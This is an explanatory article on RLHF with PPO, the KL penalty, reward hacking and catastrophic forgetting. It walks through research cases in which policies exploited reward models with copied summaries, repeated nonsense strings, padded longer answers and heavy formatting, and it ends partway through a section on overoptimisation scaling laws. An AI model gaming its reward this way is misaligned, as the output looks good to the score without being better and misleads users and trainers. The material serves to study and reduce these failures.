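# Reward hacking and catastrophic forgetting in RLHF fine-tuning of language models

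## How RLHF with PPO works and where it can fail

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare answers, a second network learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the language model is then trained to raise the score this network gives its answers. OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3, which mostly continued whatever text it received, into InstructGPT, which followed instructions. ChatGPT came out of the same approach. To train the language model against the second network's score, OpenAI used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which became the default algorithm for RLHF.

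The language model can find answers that score well without being good, which researchers call reward hacking. It can also lose abilities it had before fine-tuning, which they call catastrophic forgetting. Both failures can happen even when every part of the training works as designed.

### Demonstrations, then comparisons

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The probability of a whole response to a prompt is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to each of its tokens in turn. Reinforcement learning researchers call the resulting distribution over responses a policy, and they usually use the same word for the language model being trained.

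Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the InstructGPT recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They began with GPT-3 in three sizes, the largest with 175 billion parameters, and hired about 40 contractors. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the contractors wrote good responses and the model learned to imitate them through training steps that raised the probability of the next token in the contractor's text. The dataset held about 13,000 prompts, and training went over it 16 times. Loss on held-out demonstrations, the usual measure of overtraining, got worse after the first pass, but the team kept the extra passes because they raised both the reward-model score and the ratings from human judges.

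For the second stage the contractors ranked responses instead of writing them. A contractor got between four and nine responses to one prompt, and a ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, which makes six pairs at the low end and 36 at the high end. These comparisons trained the reward model. It starts as a copy of the SFT model, except that the last layer puts out a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y. Training minimises a pairwise loss:

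$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\; E_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\; \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $y_w$ is the response that the contractor preferred, $y_l$ is the other one, D is the set of comparisons, θ stands for the network's weights, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. The gap between two scores is therefore the predicted log odds that a person will prefer the first response. If the scores are equal, the predicted chance is 50% and the pair adds 0.69 to the loss. If the preferred response leads by two points, the predicted chance is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If it trails by two points, the loss is 2.13. The loss depends only on the gaps, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues set it so that the contractors' own demonstrations had an average score of zero.

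To test how well reward models predict contractors' choices, the team split the contractors into five groups, trained on four of them and tested on the fifth. The reward models matched the choices of contractors from the training groups 72.4% of the time, and those of the held-out group 69.6% of the time. For comparison, the contractors who labelled the training data agreed with each other on about 73% of pairs. Still, the score is only an estimate of what a particular set of people would approve of, so researchers also call it the proxy reward. A second weakness, more important for what follows, is that most of the comparisons involved responses from supervised models, and only some came from models that had already gone through PPO. The third stage searches for high scores, and may therefore produce text unlike most of what the reward model was trained on.

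### PPO: advantage, value model and clipping

In the third stage, the policy receives one of about 31,000 customer prompts and generates a response, the reward model scores it, and the episode ends. People don't write or rank responses during this stage. The training is on-policy, meaning the policy learns from text it generated itself.

PPO updates the language model using the advantage, which measures how much better the reward turned out than expected. The raw score is a poor guide because what counts as high depends on the prompt. A score of 1 may be excellent for a hard request and mediocre for an easy one. Another network, the value model, supplies the expectation by predicting at each token how much reward is still to come. Ouyang and colleagues initialized their value model with the weights of the reward model. Suppose the value model predicts 0.4 at some point in a response and the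 reward from there on comes to 1.0. The advantage is 0.6, so the update makes the token at that point more probable. If the reward had come to 0.1, the advantage would have been −0.3 and the update would have made the token less probable.

The value model makes a new prediction at every token, so different parts of a response can receive different credit even though the reward model scores only the whole. Most implementations use generalised advantage estimation, which averages estimates computed one token ahead, two tokens ahead and so on. This is a compromise between the noise in complete responses and the errors of the value model.

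Generating text is expensive, so PPO can take several gradient steps on the same batch of responses. After the first of these steps the policy has changed and the batch is slightly out of date. To correct for that, PPO multiplies each advantage by a ratio, ρ, which is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the batch. Left alone, this invites trouble, because a large increase in ρ looks like a large gain. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), the paper in which John Schulman and colleagues introduced the method, therefore put a clip into the objective:

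$$J(\theta) = E_t\, \min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

$A_t$ is the advantage at token t, and ε is a small number such as 0.2. With ε = 0.2, the update pushes up the probability of a token with a positive advantage until its ratio reaches 1.2. Past 1.2 the objective is flat, so the token contributes no further push. The same happens below 0.8 for a token with a negative advantage. Because the formula takes a minimum, clipping does not weaken the correction when a token's probability has moved in the wrong direction. The ratio can still pass the limit because all tokens share the same weights, so updates driven by other tokens can move it further.

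The clip limits each update but not the total change over many updates, because it compares the new policy only with the one that generated the current batch. If that policy gave a token a probability of 10% and ε is 0.2, the incentive to raise the probability runs out at 12%. The next batch then starts from 12%, so the limit rises to 14.4%. If every batch pushed the token to its limit, ten batches would bring it to 62%, even with the clip working as designed.

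On the first gradient step of a batch, the policy being trained is identical to the one that generated the batch, so every ratio is exactly 1 and clipping has no effect. Many language-model runs take only that one step per batch, according to Lambert's online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. However, the open training recipe Tülu 3 used four steps per batch for its 8- and 70-billion-parameter models. It reduced this to one for the 405-billion-parameter model to keep training stable.

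### The KL penalty and its optimum

Something else has to limit how far the policy travels in total, and in RLHF that is the KL penalty. Before PPO begins, the team saves a frozen copy of the SFT model as the reference model. Training then maximises

$$E_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\Big( r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \Big)$$

where π is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model and β (beta) the price of drifting. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Its unit is the nat. If the policy gives a token a probability of 50% where the reference model gave it 5%, that token adds ln 10, or 2.3 nats, to the bill. Ouyang and colleagues charged the penalty token by token and added it explicitly against overoptimisation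 of the reward model. (In their final models they also put in a term for predicting ordinary pretraining text, to repair losses on benchmarks.)

The KL divergence is not symmetric. Because the samples come from the policy, the penalty is heavy where the policy produces text that the reference model would rarely produce, and much lighter where the policy stops producing text that the reference model would produce. The penalty is also computed only on the training prompts. More than 96% of the InstructGPT data was in English, so drift in how the model handles French text would have added little to the total penalty.

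Practitioners choose β by trial and error. The first team to apply RLHF to language models, in 2019, set a target for the KL divergence and used a controller that raised β a little when the divergence was above the target and lowered it when the divergence was below. Lambert recounts in *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training that later practice moved to a small constant β, or to none in some newer kinds of training.

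For a given β one can write down exactly where the penalised objective has its maximum. For each prompt, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\; \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Under the optimal policy, π*, each response's probability is its probability under the reference model times exp(reward/β), divided by Z(x). Z(x) is the sum of these products over all responses, so the probabilities sum to one. Substituting this expression turns the objective for one prompt into β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* maximizes the objective.

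A toy case with two possible responses shows the effect of β. An honest answer has a reference probability of 0.99, a proxy reward of 1 and a true value of 1. An exploit has a reference probability of 0.01, a proxy reward of 3 and a true value of −1. The two-point lead means the reward model predicts, wrongly in this example, that people would choose the exploit 88% of the time. At β = 1, the weights are 0.99 × e¹ ≈ 2.69 for the honest answer and 0.01 × e³ ≈ 0.20 for the exploit, which gives the exploit a probability of about 7%. At β = 0.2, the exponents are 5 and 15, so the weights become roughly 147 and 32,690, and the exploit's probability rises to about 99.6%.

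| Policy | Probability of the exploit | Average proxy reward | Average true value | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1% | 1.02 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 7% | 1.14 | 0.86 | 0.08 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 36% | 1.71 | 0.29 | 0.99 |
| Optimum at β = 0.2 | 99.6% | 2.99 | −0.99 | 4.56 |

Each row below the first scores better on the measure that training uses and worse on the one that people care about. Between β = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the exploit goes from a minority of the policy's responses to nearly all of them. The change is this abrupt because β is inside an exponential. In real training, there are usually also responses that are both better and higher-scoring, so true quality can rise for a while before the exploits dominate. A real run also doesn't have to reach the optimum. It starts at the reference model and moves away step by step, so stopping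 early also limits drift.

The example also shows that the penalty discourages answers that are rare under the reference model, whether or not they are wrong. An excellent answer with a reference probability of 0.01 and a proxy reward of 3 would also end up with a probability of 7% at β = 1, so a β that holds back exploits holds back real improvements too. The penalty is also weak against bad habits that are already common. If the reference model gave the exploit 30% of the time, the optimum at β = 1 would give it 76% of the time. Changing β cannot correct the underlying error, which is the exploit's proxy reward of 3.

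### The two failures and how to detect them

Reward hacking means raising the reward-model score through features that do not make the response better. This score, the proxy reward, cannot reveal hacking on its own, because it can rise both when answers improve and when the policy exploits a weakness in the reward model. Detecting hacking requires a second measure that the experimenter is willing to treat as true, called the gold reward, such as fresh human ratings or scores from a larger reward model that stands in for human raters. The experimenter tracks both rewards during training. Overoptimisation is the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while the gold reward falls. Some hacking can occur earlier, while real improvements still outweigh it on average, so a gold reward that has not yet fallen does not rule out hacking.

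Reward hacking and a general collapse in quality are easy to confuse, partly because they can produce similar outputs. The Manning edition of Lambert's textbook lists repeated text, sudden switches of language and masses of special characters among the signs of over-optimisation. Gibberish counts as hacking if the reward model scores it highly, because the policy has then found an exploit. If the proxy reward falls together with the gold reward, the policy has broken, and looking for a flaw in the reward model will not help. Too large a learning rate or a software error can cause this, and a very large KL divergence is a common symptom.

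Lambert describes an example from TMax, a 2026 training recipe that he and his colleagues developed for agents that work in a computer terminal. Instabilities were absent in tasks with fewer than five turns and grew once tasks ran past ten. He attributes such instability partly to numerical differences between the software that generates text and the software that trains the model. A small KL penalty made the collapse milder but lowered the reward, so the final recipe omitted it.

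Catastrophic forgetting is a marked drop in performance, after new training, on tasks the model could already do. The test here compares scores from before and after training, using benchmarks unrelated to the reward, such as reading comprehension or translation. A comparison with the pretrained model measures the combined effect of SFT and PPO, so finding out which one caused a loss requires scores from each stage. Alignment tax is a broader term for any fall in capability benchmark scores that comes with alignment training, whatever its cause.

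The broader term is useful because a model can score lower on a benchmark without losing the skill being tested. After RLHF, a model may wrap a one-word answer in three polite sentences that the benchmark's scoring script fails to parse, or it may decline a question it could answer. In such cases, training has only made the skill less likely to appear. Researchers can test for this by putting a few worked examples in the prompt or retraining the model very briefly. The skill is better described as suppressed if performance returns at once, and as forgotten if the model has to learn the task almost from scratch.

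Changing only the prompt can improve a model's responses. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, but in only 71% when GPT-3, with the same weights, had a few examples in its prompt. A benchmark score measures how a model performs with one kind of prompt, so a report of forgetting that rests on a single prompt format deserves some suspicion.

### PPO and learned rewards in 2025 and 2026

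Developers now choose the parts of the 2022 pipeline separately. For mathematics, code and formal proofs, they have largely replaced the learned reward model with verifiable rewards, in which a deterministic checker scores the response. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) lists unit tests, answer verifiers and theorem provers as examples. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) credits the shift to the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and to open recipes such as Tülu 3. Developers also use PPO less, mostly in favour of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which drops the value model and judges each response against the average of several others to the same prompt. GRPO needs roughly half the memory and computation. Researchers still combine PPO with verifiable rewards, as *More Powerful,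 Less Verifiable?* (2026) does for one of its baselines. Developers are also dropping the KL penalty when they train agents. According to Lambert, the developers of GLM-5 removed it to speed up learning, and the Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference model. He attributes this to verifiable rewards being much less prone to overoptimisation, which is plausible, although a test suite with gaps is also a proxy. Developers still use learned rewards where no program can check the result, as with tone, tact or the quality of a summary.

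## Copying, nonsense and padding: what policies learned to exploit

Summarisation was an early test case for RLHF. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2, a 774-million-parameter model from OpenAI, to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. Raters at Scale AI, a data-labelling company, saw four summaries of the same text and picked the best. The reward model learned from about 60,000 such choices for each dataset.

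The team also tried two easier tasks, continuing a passage of fiction cheerfully or with vivid physical detail. For these, 5,000 choices were enough. Raters preferred the trained model to plain GPT-2 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for detail.

### Summaries that copied

The summarisers seemed to do even better. Raters preferred their summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. These numbers worried Ziegler and colleagues, who examined the summaries and found that most of the text was copied. The policies copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news. In the human-written news summaries, 96.7% of sentences were new, according to OpenAI's blog post *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019).

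Copying the first three sentences of the source, which requires no training, did better still. Raters preferred those sentences to the trained policy's summary for 55% of the Reddit posts and 60% of the news articles.

The instructions explain part of this. Raters were told to mark down summaries containing information that was not in the text, but the instructions did not mention copying. The task was also hard, and even the researchers agreed with each other on the best of four summaries only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Checking whether a sentence appears in the source is far quicker than judging a paraphrase, and OpenAI concluded that raters in a hurry could follow the rule "if the summary copies, then select it."

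Copying did bring a real benefit, which was accuracy. The researchers checked 30 summaries per dataset and found that the copying policy made only supported claims in 29 of the news summaries and 26 of the Reddit ones. Plain GPT-2 managed six of 30 on each. The policy was also selective about what it copied. It opened 78% of its news summaries with the article's first three words, but only 1.4% when the article began with a label such as "Winner:". (Plain GPT-2 skipped such openings too, so the reward model may not deserve the credit.)

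Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on the gold reward. If the gold reward is the raters' choices, it doesn't count, because the policy wrote summaries the raters preferred. But the researchers found the human-written summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message, so by their judgement the policy had gained score from a feature that didn't improve its summaries. The weakness was in the labels, so more labels of the same kind could not remove it. The team retrained the reward model 19 times during the run, each time adding choices among the current policy's outputs. This keeps the reward model's training data close to what the policy currently writes, but the new choices came from raters who used the same shortcut.

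When the team ran SFT on human-written summaries before the reinforcement learning, the final policy copied much less, only 6% of the time on Reddit and 30% on news. It isn't clear why. The supervised model had copied news sentences about twice as often as plain GPT-2 (16% against 8%), so a lower starting rate cannot explain it. The policy that copied less was also less accurate, with 20 of 30 news summaries and 11 of 30 Reddit summaries free of unsupported claims. Raters preferred the policy that copied more on both datasets.

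### High-scoring nonsense and a flipped sign

In another test, Ziegler and colleagues replaced the raters with a classifier trained on Amazon reviews. The policy continued passages of fiction, and its reward was the classifier's log odds that the text was positive. Without the KL penalty, the policy continued a declaration of love, a quarrel and a conversation about an exploded aircraft with the same words: "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

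The classifier gave such text an average score of about 8, which corresponds to a 99.97% probability that the text was positive. It had been trained on reviews written by people, which didn't include strings like this. The team also tried an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for varied outputs, but it only produced more varied nonsense, such as "Love this ride instantly tightly". In the other runs, the KL penalty prevented this exploit.

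The same project produced another bad result by accident. While reorganising the code, someone introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward in a run meant to produce cheerful text. Reversing the whole objective would normally lead to gibberish, because the policy would then earn reward for moving away from the reference model. But the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so for that term the two reversals cancelled out. The run therefore maximised

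$$-r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

This objective rewards natural-sounding text with the lowest possible score. Raters had instructions to treat sexually explicit passages as strongly negative, so the policy soon wrote only such passages, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had finished. They proposed letting any rater halt a run that was going wrong, much as the Andon cord in Toyota's factories stops the production line.

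This was a coding fault, not reward hacking. The reward model gave explicit text a low score, as raters would have. The proxy and gold rewards therefore agreed, and the sign error made PPO lower both. In reward hacking, the code works but the score is wrong. In the training logs, the reward model's raw score falls after a sign error and rises when the policy has found an exploit. Correcting the sign fixes the coding fault, but no change to the code would have stopped raters from approving copied sentences.

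### Human preference rises, then falls

A year later, Nisan Stiennon and several of the same colleagues returned to Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They used larger models, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, and began with SFT. This time they gathered comparisons in large batches between training runs, as the 2019 paper had recommended, and kept in close contact with the raters. The raters now agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%).

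In the main evaluation in OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, people compared each model's summaries of unseen posts with the ones the posts' authors had written. They preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF policy's summaries 61% of the time, but preferred those of a supervised model about ten times larger only 43% of the time.

Stiennon and colleagues then tested how hard a policy can optimise a reward model before the scores stop being useful. They trained several policies against one frozen reward model, an earlier version of the one used for their main results, and gave each policy a different β so that the policies ended up at different distances from the reference model. Raters compared each policy's summaries with the human-written ones, and the researchers checked the reward model's predictions against the raters' preferences.

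At small KL divergences, human preference rose with the reward model's score. At larger divergences, predicted preference kept rising while actual preference fell. At the largest, the scores were anti-correlated with human preference, so higher-scoring summaries tended to be worse. Because the raters were people, this is direct evidence of overoptimisation, but it covers only one task and one reward model. Later work with a simulated rater made it possible to fit a formula to the curve.

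One post came from a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics. The overoptimised policy's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" and ended with a plea, full of swear words, to change some policy. Its summary of a post about an employee contained the same misspelling, "postponees", and nearly the same plea. Both summaries still conveyed roughly what their posts were about, unlike the nonsense from 2019, which was unrelated to the prompt.

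We can only guess why such text scores well. Many Reddit posts are requests for help, so a good summary often names the writer, the obstacle and what the writer wants. The overoptimised summaries include all of these, and the reward model had probably seen few texts that did so but were this badly written. Rewards that aren't learned can be overoptimised too. When the team selected summaries by ROUGE, which counts the words that a summary shares with a human-written one, quality peaked earlier and at a lower level than with the reward model.

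The same experiments showed a milder bias against shorter summaries. People edited summaries to improve them, and the team checked whether the reward model scored the edited versions higher. When the edits made a summary shorter, other people preferred the edited version about 76% of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model favoured it only about 63% of the time.

### How much of the gain was length

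In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tried to measure how much of PPO's improvement comes from writing more. They trained Meta's Llama-7B language model on three datasets. WebGPT contains questions with long answers that human raters compared. Stack contains technical questions from StackExchange and uses upvotes in place of rater preferences. RLCD contains conversations in which a language model was told to write both a good and a bad reply, without human raters.

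PPO made answers longer on all three, so the team sorted answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and measured how much the score rose within each bucket. Suppose that before training, short answers score 0 on average, long ones score 1, and 90% of answers are short. The overall average is 0.1. After training, each kind scores 0.1 more and 90% of answers are long, so the average is 1.0. Of the 0.9 gain, only 0.1, or 11%, came from better answers at a given length, and the rest came from the shift towards long answers.

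| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before PPO (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after PPO (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain within length buckets | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over SFT, PPO with the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over SFT, PPO rewarded for length only | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The 2% for WebGPT is the most striking figure, but it is fragile because PPO made the answers so much longer that few buckets held answers from both models. In a run with three times the KL penalty, the answer lengths overlapped more and the share was 15%, which is still small. On Stack, the supervised model's answers were already near the maximum length, so PPO had less room to gain score by adding text.

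For the last row of the table, the team threw away the reward model and rewarded only length:

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

L is a target length, for example 156 tokens on WebGPT. An answer of 156 tokens gets the full reward of 1, and an answer of 78 or 234 tokens gets 0.5. The formula doesn't depend on the question or on whether the answer is correct. Even so, policies trained on it beat the supervised model about as often as policies trained with a learned reward model did.

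These win rates come from a simulated judge, a set of prompted OpenAI models, which may itself favour long answers. Singhal and colleagues tested for this by sampling eight answers from the supervised model and keeping the longest. On WebGPT, these answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time, while the length-trained policy won 56% with answers of 118 tokens. The result on RLCD was similar, so the judge was responding to something besides length on those two datasets. But on Stack, the longest of eight won 57% of the time, almost as often as PPO, so a bias towards length could explain PPO's entire advantage there.

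Training on length alone may work because of the KL penalty. Without the penalty, the length-trained policy's win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD, although its answers were longer. Singhal and colleagues suggest that repetitive filler is unlikely under the reference model, so the penalty discourages it. A policy that must write more while staying close to the reference model may add description instead.

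Tripling β during PPO to limit length shortened the average WebGPT answer from 230 tokens to 120, but the judge preferred the result to standard PPO only 45% of the time. On RLCD, the same change didn't shorten answers at all. When the team subtracted points for length, training on WebGPT and Stack failed to raise the reward. In every successful run, answers were still longer than before PPO, and the reward was lower than with standard PPO.

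Changing the comparison data did not easily fix the problem either. The team balanced the WebGPT data so that longer answers were no longer preferred more often than shorter ones. This removed the correlation between score and length, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than chance. Some of that loss may come from having less data, since balancing discards comparisons. Still, the drop suggests that much of what this reward model had learned was to prefer longer answers.

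### From a correlation to a target

Longer answers were only slightly more common among the preferred ones in these datasets. The formulas for the reward model and the optimal policy show how such a weak tendency can dominate training.

Suppose raters choose the longer of two answers 60% of the time, and length is the only feature the reward model can detect. The pairwise loss is then lowest when the longer answer scores higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, which accurately reflects how often raters prefer it.

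PPO maximises the reward, including those 0.41 points. At the optimum, the probability ratio of the long answer to the short one is their ratio under the reference model multiplied by exp(0.41/β). Singhal and colleagues used a β of 0.04, which makes the multiplier 1.5 to the power of 25, or about 25,000. If the reference model gave both answers equally often, the optimal policy would almost never give the short one, even though raters chose it 40% of the time. Real runs stop well before the optimum, but every update pushes in this direction.

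The policy can also write answers longer than those raters compared. If the paired answers typically differed by 50 tokens and the score rises evenly with length, an answer 130 tokens longer gets an extra 1.05 points. That gap implies that 74% of raters would prefer the longer answer, although no rater may ever have seen such a pair.

Length is also easy to change. Some of the policy's sampled answers to a prompt will be longer than others by chance, so PPO always has variation in length to reinforce. To write longer answers, the policy mostly has to delay the token that ends the response, whereas more accurate answers may require knowledge it lacks. GPT-2's copying probably grew in a similar way. The model already copied now and then before fine-tuning, the copied summaries tended to win, and a copied sentence is easy to produce from any text.

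### When longer answers are better

One can object that people often want longer answers. Explaining a recommendation or warning about an exception makes a reply more useful, but also longer. If raters preferred such answers because they were more useful, a policy that learned to write them has improved, and calling its gain a length effect would be misleading.

Stiennon and colleagues found that their 6.7-billion-parameter policy wrote longer summaries than people did. Raters preferred its summaries to the human-written ones about 70% of the time. That figure fell to about 65% after the team controlled for length, so most of the advantage came from something other than length. Singhal and colleagues accept that optimising for length can be legitimate when it brings more information.

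The bucket method cannot separate padding from useful detail, because it puts an answer with two more useful facts in the same bucket as an answer with two more empty sentences. The shares in the table show how much of the gain came with added length, which is an upper limit on how much came from padding. The experiment with the length-only reward is stronger evidence of padding, because that reward did not distinguish useful facts from empty sentences. But it mainly shows that the learned reward models added little by the judge's standard, and the longer answers may still have been better than the short ones they replaced.

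A cleaner test changes an answer's length while keeping its correctness fixed. Maths questions allow this, because a correct answer can be a single number or several hundred words. *One Bias After Another* (2026) describes such a test, in which a language model expanded correct answers to an average of 477 words. The researchers required only that length should not lead a reward model to score a wrong answer above a right one, so scores could still vary with length.

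### Length and style bias in current reward models

Length affected the scores of every reward model tested in *One Bias After Another*, though in different directions. An older one, built on Microsoft's DeBERTa, gave higher scores to wordy answers. Some of the newest had the opposite fault and could score a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Researchers have spent several years correcting for length, and some corrections have apparently gone too far. The claim that reward models favour long answers was a fair summary in 2023 but is now too simple.

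Length is only one of several superficial features that can affect a score. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures others by counting paragraph breaks, exclamation marks (as in "Sure!") and the asterisks that mark bold text. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) lists more biases that researchers have found in reward models, including biases toward overconfidence, redundant whitespace, invented supporting details and flattery, which has its own literature.

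*Reward Bias Substitution* mainly argues that correcting one bias redirects optimisation towards the others. The toy calculation above suggests why. If a correction removes the 0.41 points for length but leaves 0.3 points for bold text, then at a β of 0.04 the optimum still multiplies the relative probability of bold answers by about 1,800. The argument depends on each biased feature carrying some real information about quality. That information is also why a reward model learns these features and why removing them all can make it less accurate.

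Answers can also grow longer during training without a preference-trained reward model. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2026 experiment in which Mahmoud and colleagues trained a policy with GRPO, scoring its answers against written checklists, and the answers grew longer. Criteria that required something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight, and longer answers met more of them.

A reward model can do well on ordinary comparisons by following style, so benchmark designers now look for cases where style favors the worse response. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses one set of comparisons where the better response has the plainer style, and selects another from 140,000 human votes on the Arena platform, keeping cases where people rejected the longer or more heavily formatted answer.

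The imbalance in the data can be much larger than the 60% in the toy example, particularly when models write the answers and no person compares them. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examines pairs for direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The preferred answer came from a larger Qwen3 model and the rejected answer from a smaller one. The preferred answer was longer in about 82% of pairs, with a median difference of more than 500 characters.

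Pairs involving another model family, Olmo 2, had almost no such imbalance, with the preferred answer longer only 55% of the time. Yet one of the Olmo 2 pairings still gave disappointing results after training, so the researchers looked at formatting, such as bold text and the hash signs that mark headings, in answers to school maths problems. In the pairings they plotted, a simple classifier using only these features could easily identify which model had written an answer. A policy trained on such pairs can lower its loss by copying the larger model's formatting, whether or not it gets better at maths.

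## Measuring overoptimisation against a simulated human

In the 2020 summarisation experiments, human preference rose and then fell as policies moved away from the reference model. Each point on that curve required new human ratings, so it was too expensive to determine the curve's exact shape or what moves its peak. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this cost in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by replacing the human raters with a large reward model.

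### A large reward model as the gold standard

Measuring small differences in quality takes many comparisons. Distinguishing a 52% preference rate from an even split takes roughly 2,500, and a curve needs many such estimates for each reward model studied.

Gao and colleagues took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the truth. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They set aside 10% of the labels for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, against each proxy. The gold model also scored the policy's responses, but these scores were not used in the optimisation. The team shifted the scores so that the initial policy averaged zero,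 and scaled the gold scores to a variance of one. A gold reward of 1 therefore means one standard deviation above the starting average.

They optimised using PPO and best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy's weights unchanged, generates n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL divergence from the initial policy depends only on n and equals log n − (n−1)/n, which is 0.6 nats for the best of four and 5.9 nats for the best of 1,000.

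One of the test questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A 12-million-parameter proxy scored "A sponge" highest of ten responses, at 0.23. The highest of 100 was a description of a tornado, at 0.90. The gold model gave the sponge 0.48 and the tornado −0.34. The proxy's highest of 30,000 was a pothole, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55.

So the gold model also scored the pothole above the sponge. Its scores are another network's estimate of quality, and the experiment measures how far a proxy departs from them. This design cannot detect raters' mistakes. For example, a gold model trained on the choices of the 2019 raters would probably have given copied summaries high scores too. The gold model and the proxies also share the GPT-3 architecture and may share some errors, in which case the experiment would understate overoptimisation.

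### Two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence. For small changes to a policy, KL grows with the square of the change, so its root behaves more like an ordinary distance. Two formulas fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The first is for best-of-n sampling and the second is for reinforcement learning, and each has its own fitted values of a and b. (The paper writes α and β, but β is also the usual symbol for the weight of the KL penalty.) Roughly, a describes how fast real quality improves with distance, and b describes how fast that improvement gives way to exploitation.

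The peak of the second curve is where its slope, a − b log d − b, equals zero. This gives

$$d_{\text{peak}} = \exp\left(\frac{a}{b} - 1\right), \qquad R_{\text{peak}} = b\, d_{\text{peak}}$$

The gain falls back to zero when log d reaches a/b. At that point, d is e times as large as at the gain's peak, and the KL divergence is about 7.4 times as large.

With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.4, the peak is at d = e^1.5 ≈ 4.48, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 20 nats.

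| KL from the initial policy (nats) | Gold reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.45 |
| 9 | 1.68 |
| 20 (peak) | 1.79 |
| 50 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 0.79 |
| 148 | 0 |
| 200 | −0.84 |

More than half of the gain arrives within the first nat. The curve is also quite flat around its peak. Whatever the values of a and b, stopping at half the peak's KL loses about 5% of the maximum gain, and running to twice the peak's KL loses about 8%. At four times the peak's KL the loss is 39%, and it grows without limit as KL increases.

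The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b with a gold reward of a²/4b, and returns to zero at twice that distance. (One caption in the paper gives a/2b as the maximum gold score, but this is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

The best-of-n formula has stronger support than the reinforcement learning formula. The team chose it after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it still held when they tested n up to 60,000, or about 10 nats. They picked the reinforcement learning formula from several candidates because it extrapolated best, but it can't be right very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, which kept climbing roughly in proportion to d.

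Random error in the proxy would explain why gold gains are smaller than proxy gains, but not why they turn into losses. Suppose the proxy score is the sum of the gold score and independent noise, both normally distributed, and the noise has a third of the gold score's variance. Each point gained on the proxy then raises the gold score by three quarters of a point on average, however high the proxy score goes. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold score mostly to policies producing text unlike anything in the proxy's training data, where a rule such as "longer is better" no longer holds. They link this to the b term.

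### Reward-model size, data and policy size

Larger proxies gave steadily better results. For reinforcement learning, *a* hardly depended on the size of the proxy, while *b* fell smoothly as the proxy grew. The formula for the peak has *b* inside an exponential, so small reductions in *b* have large effects. In the illustrative case, lowering *b* from 0.4 to 0.35 moves the peak from 20 nats to 41 and raises its height from 1.79 to 2.24.

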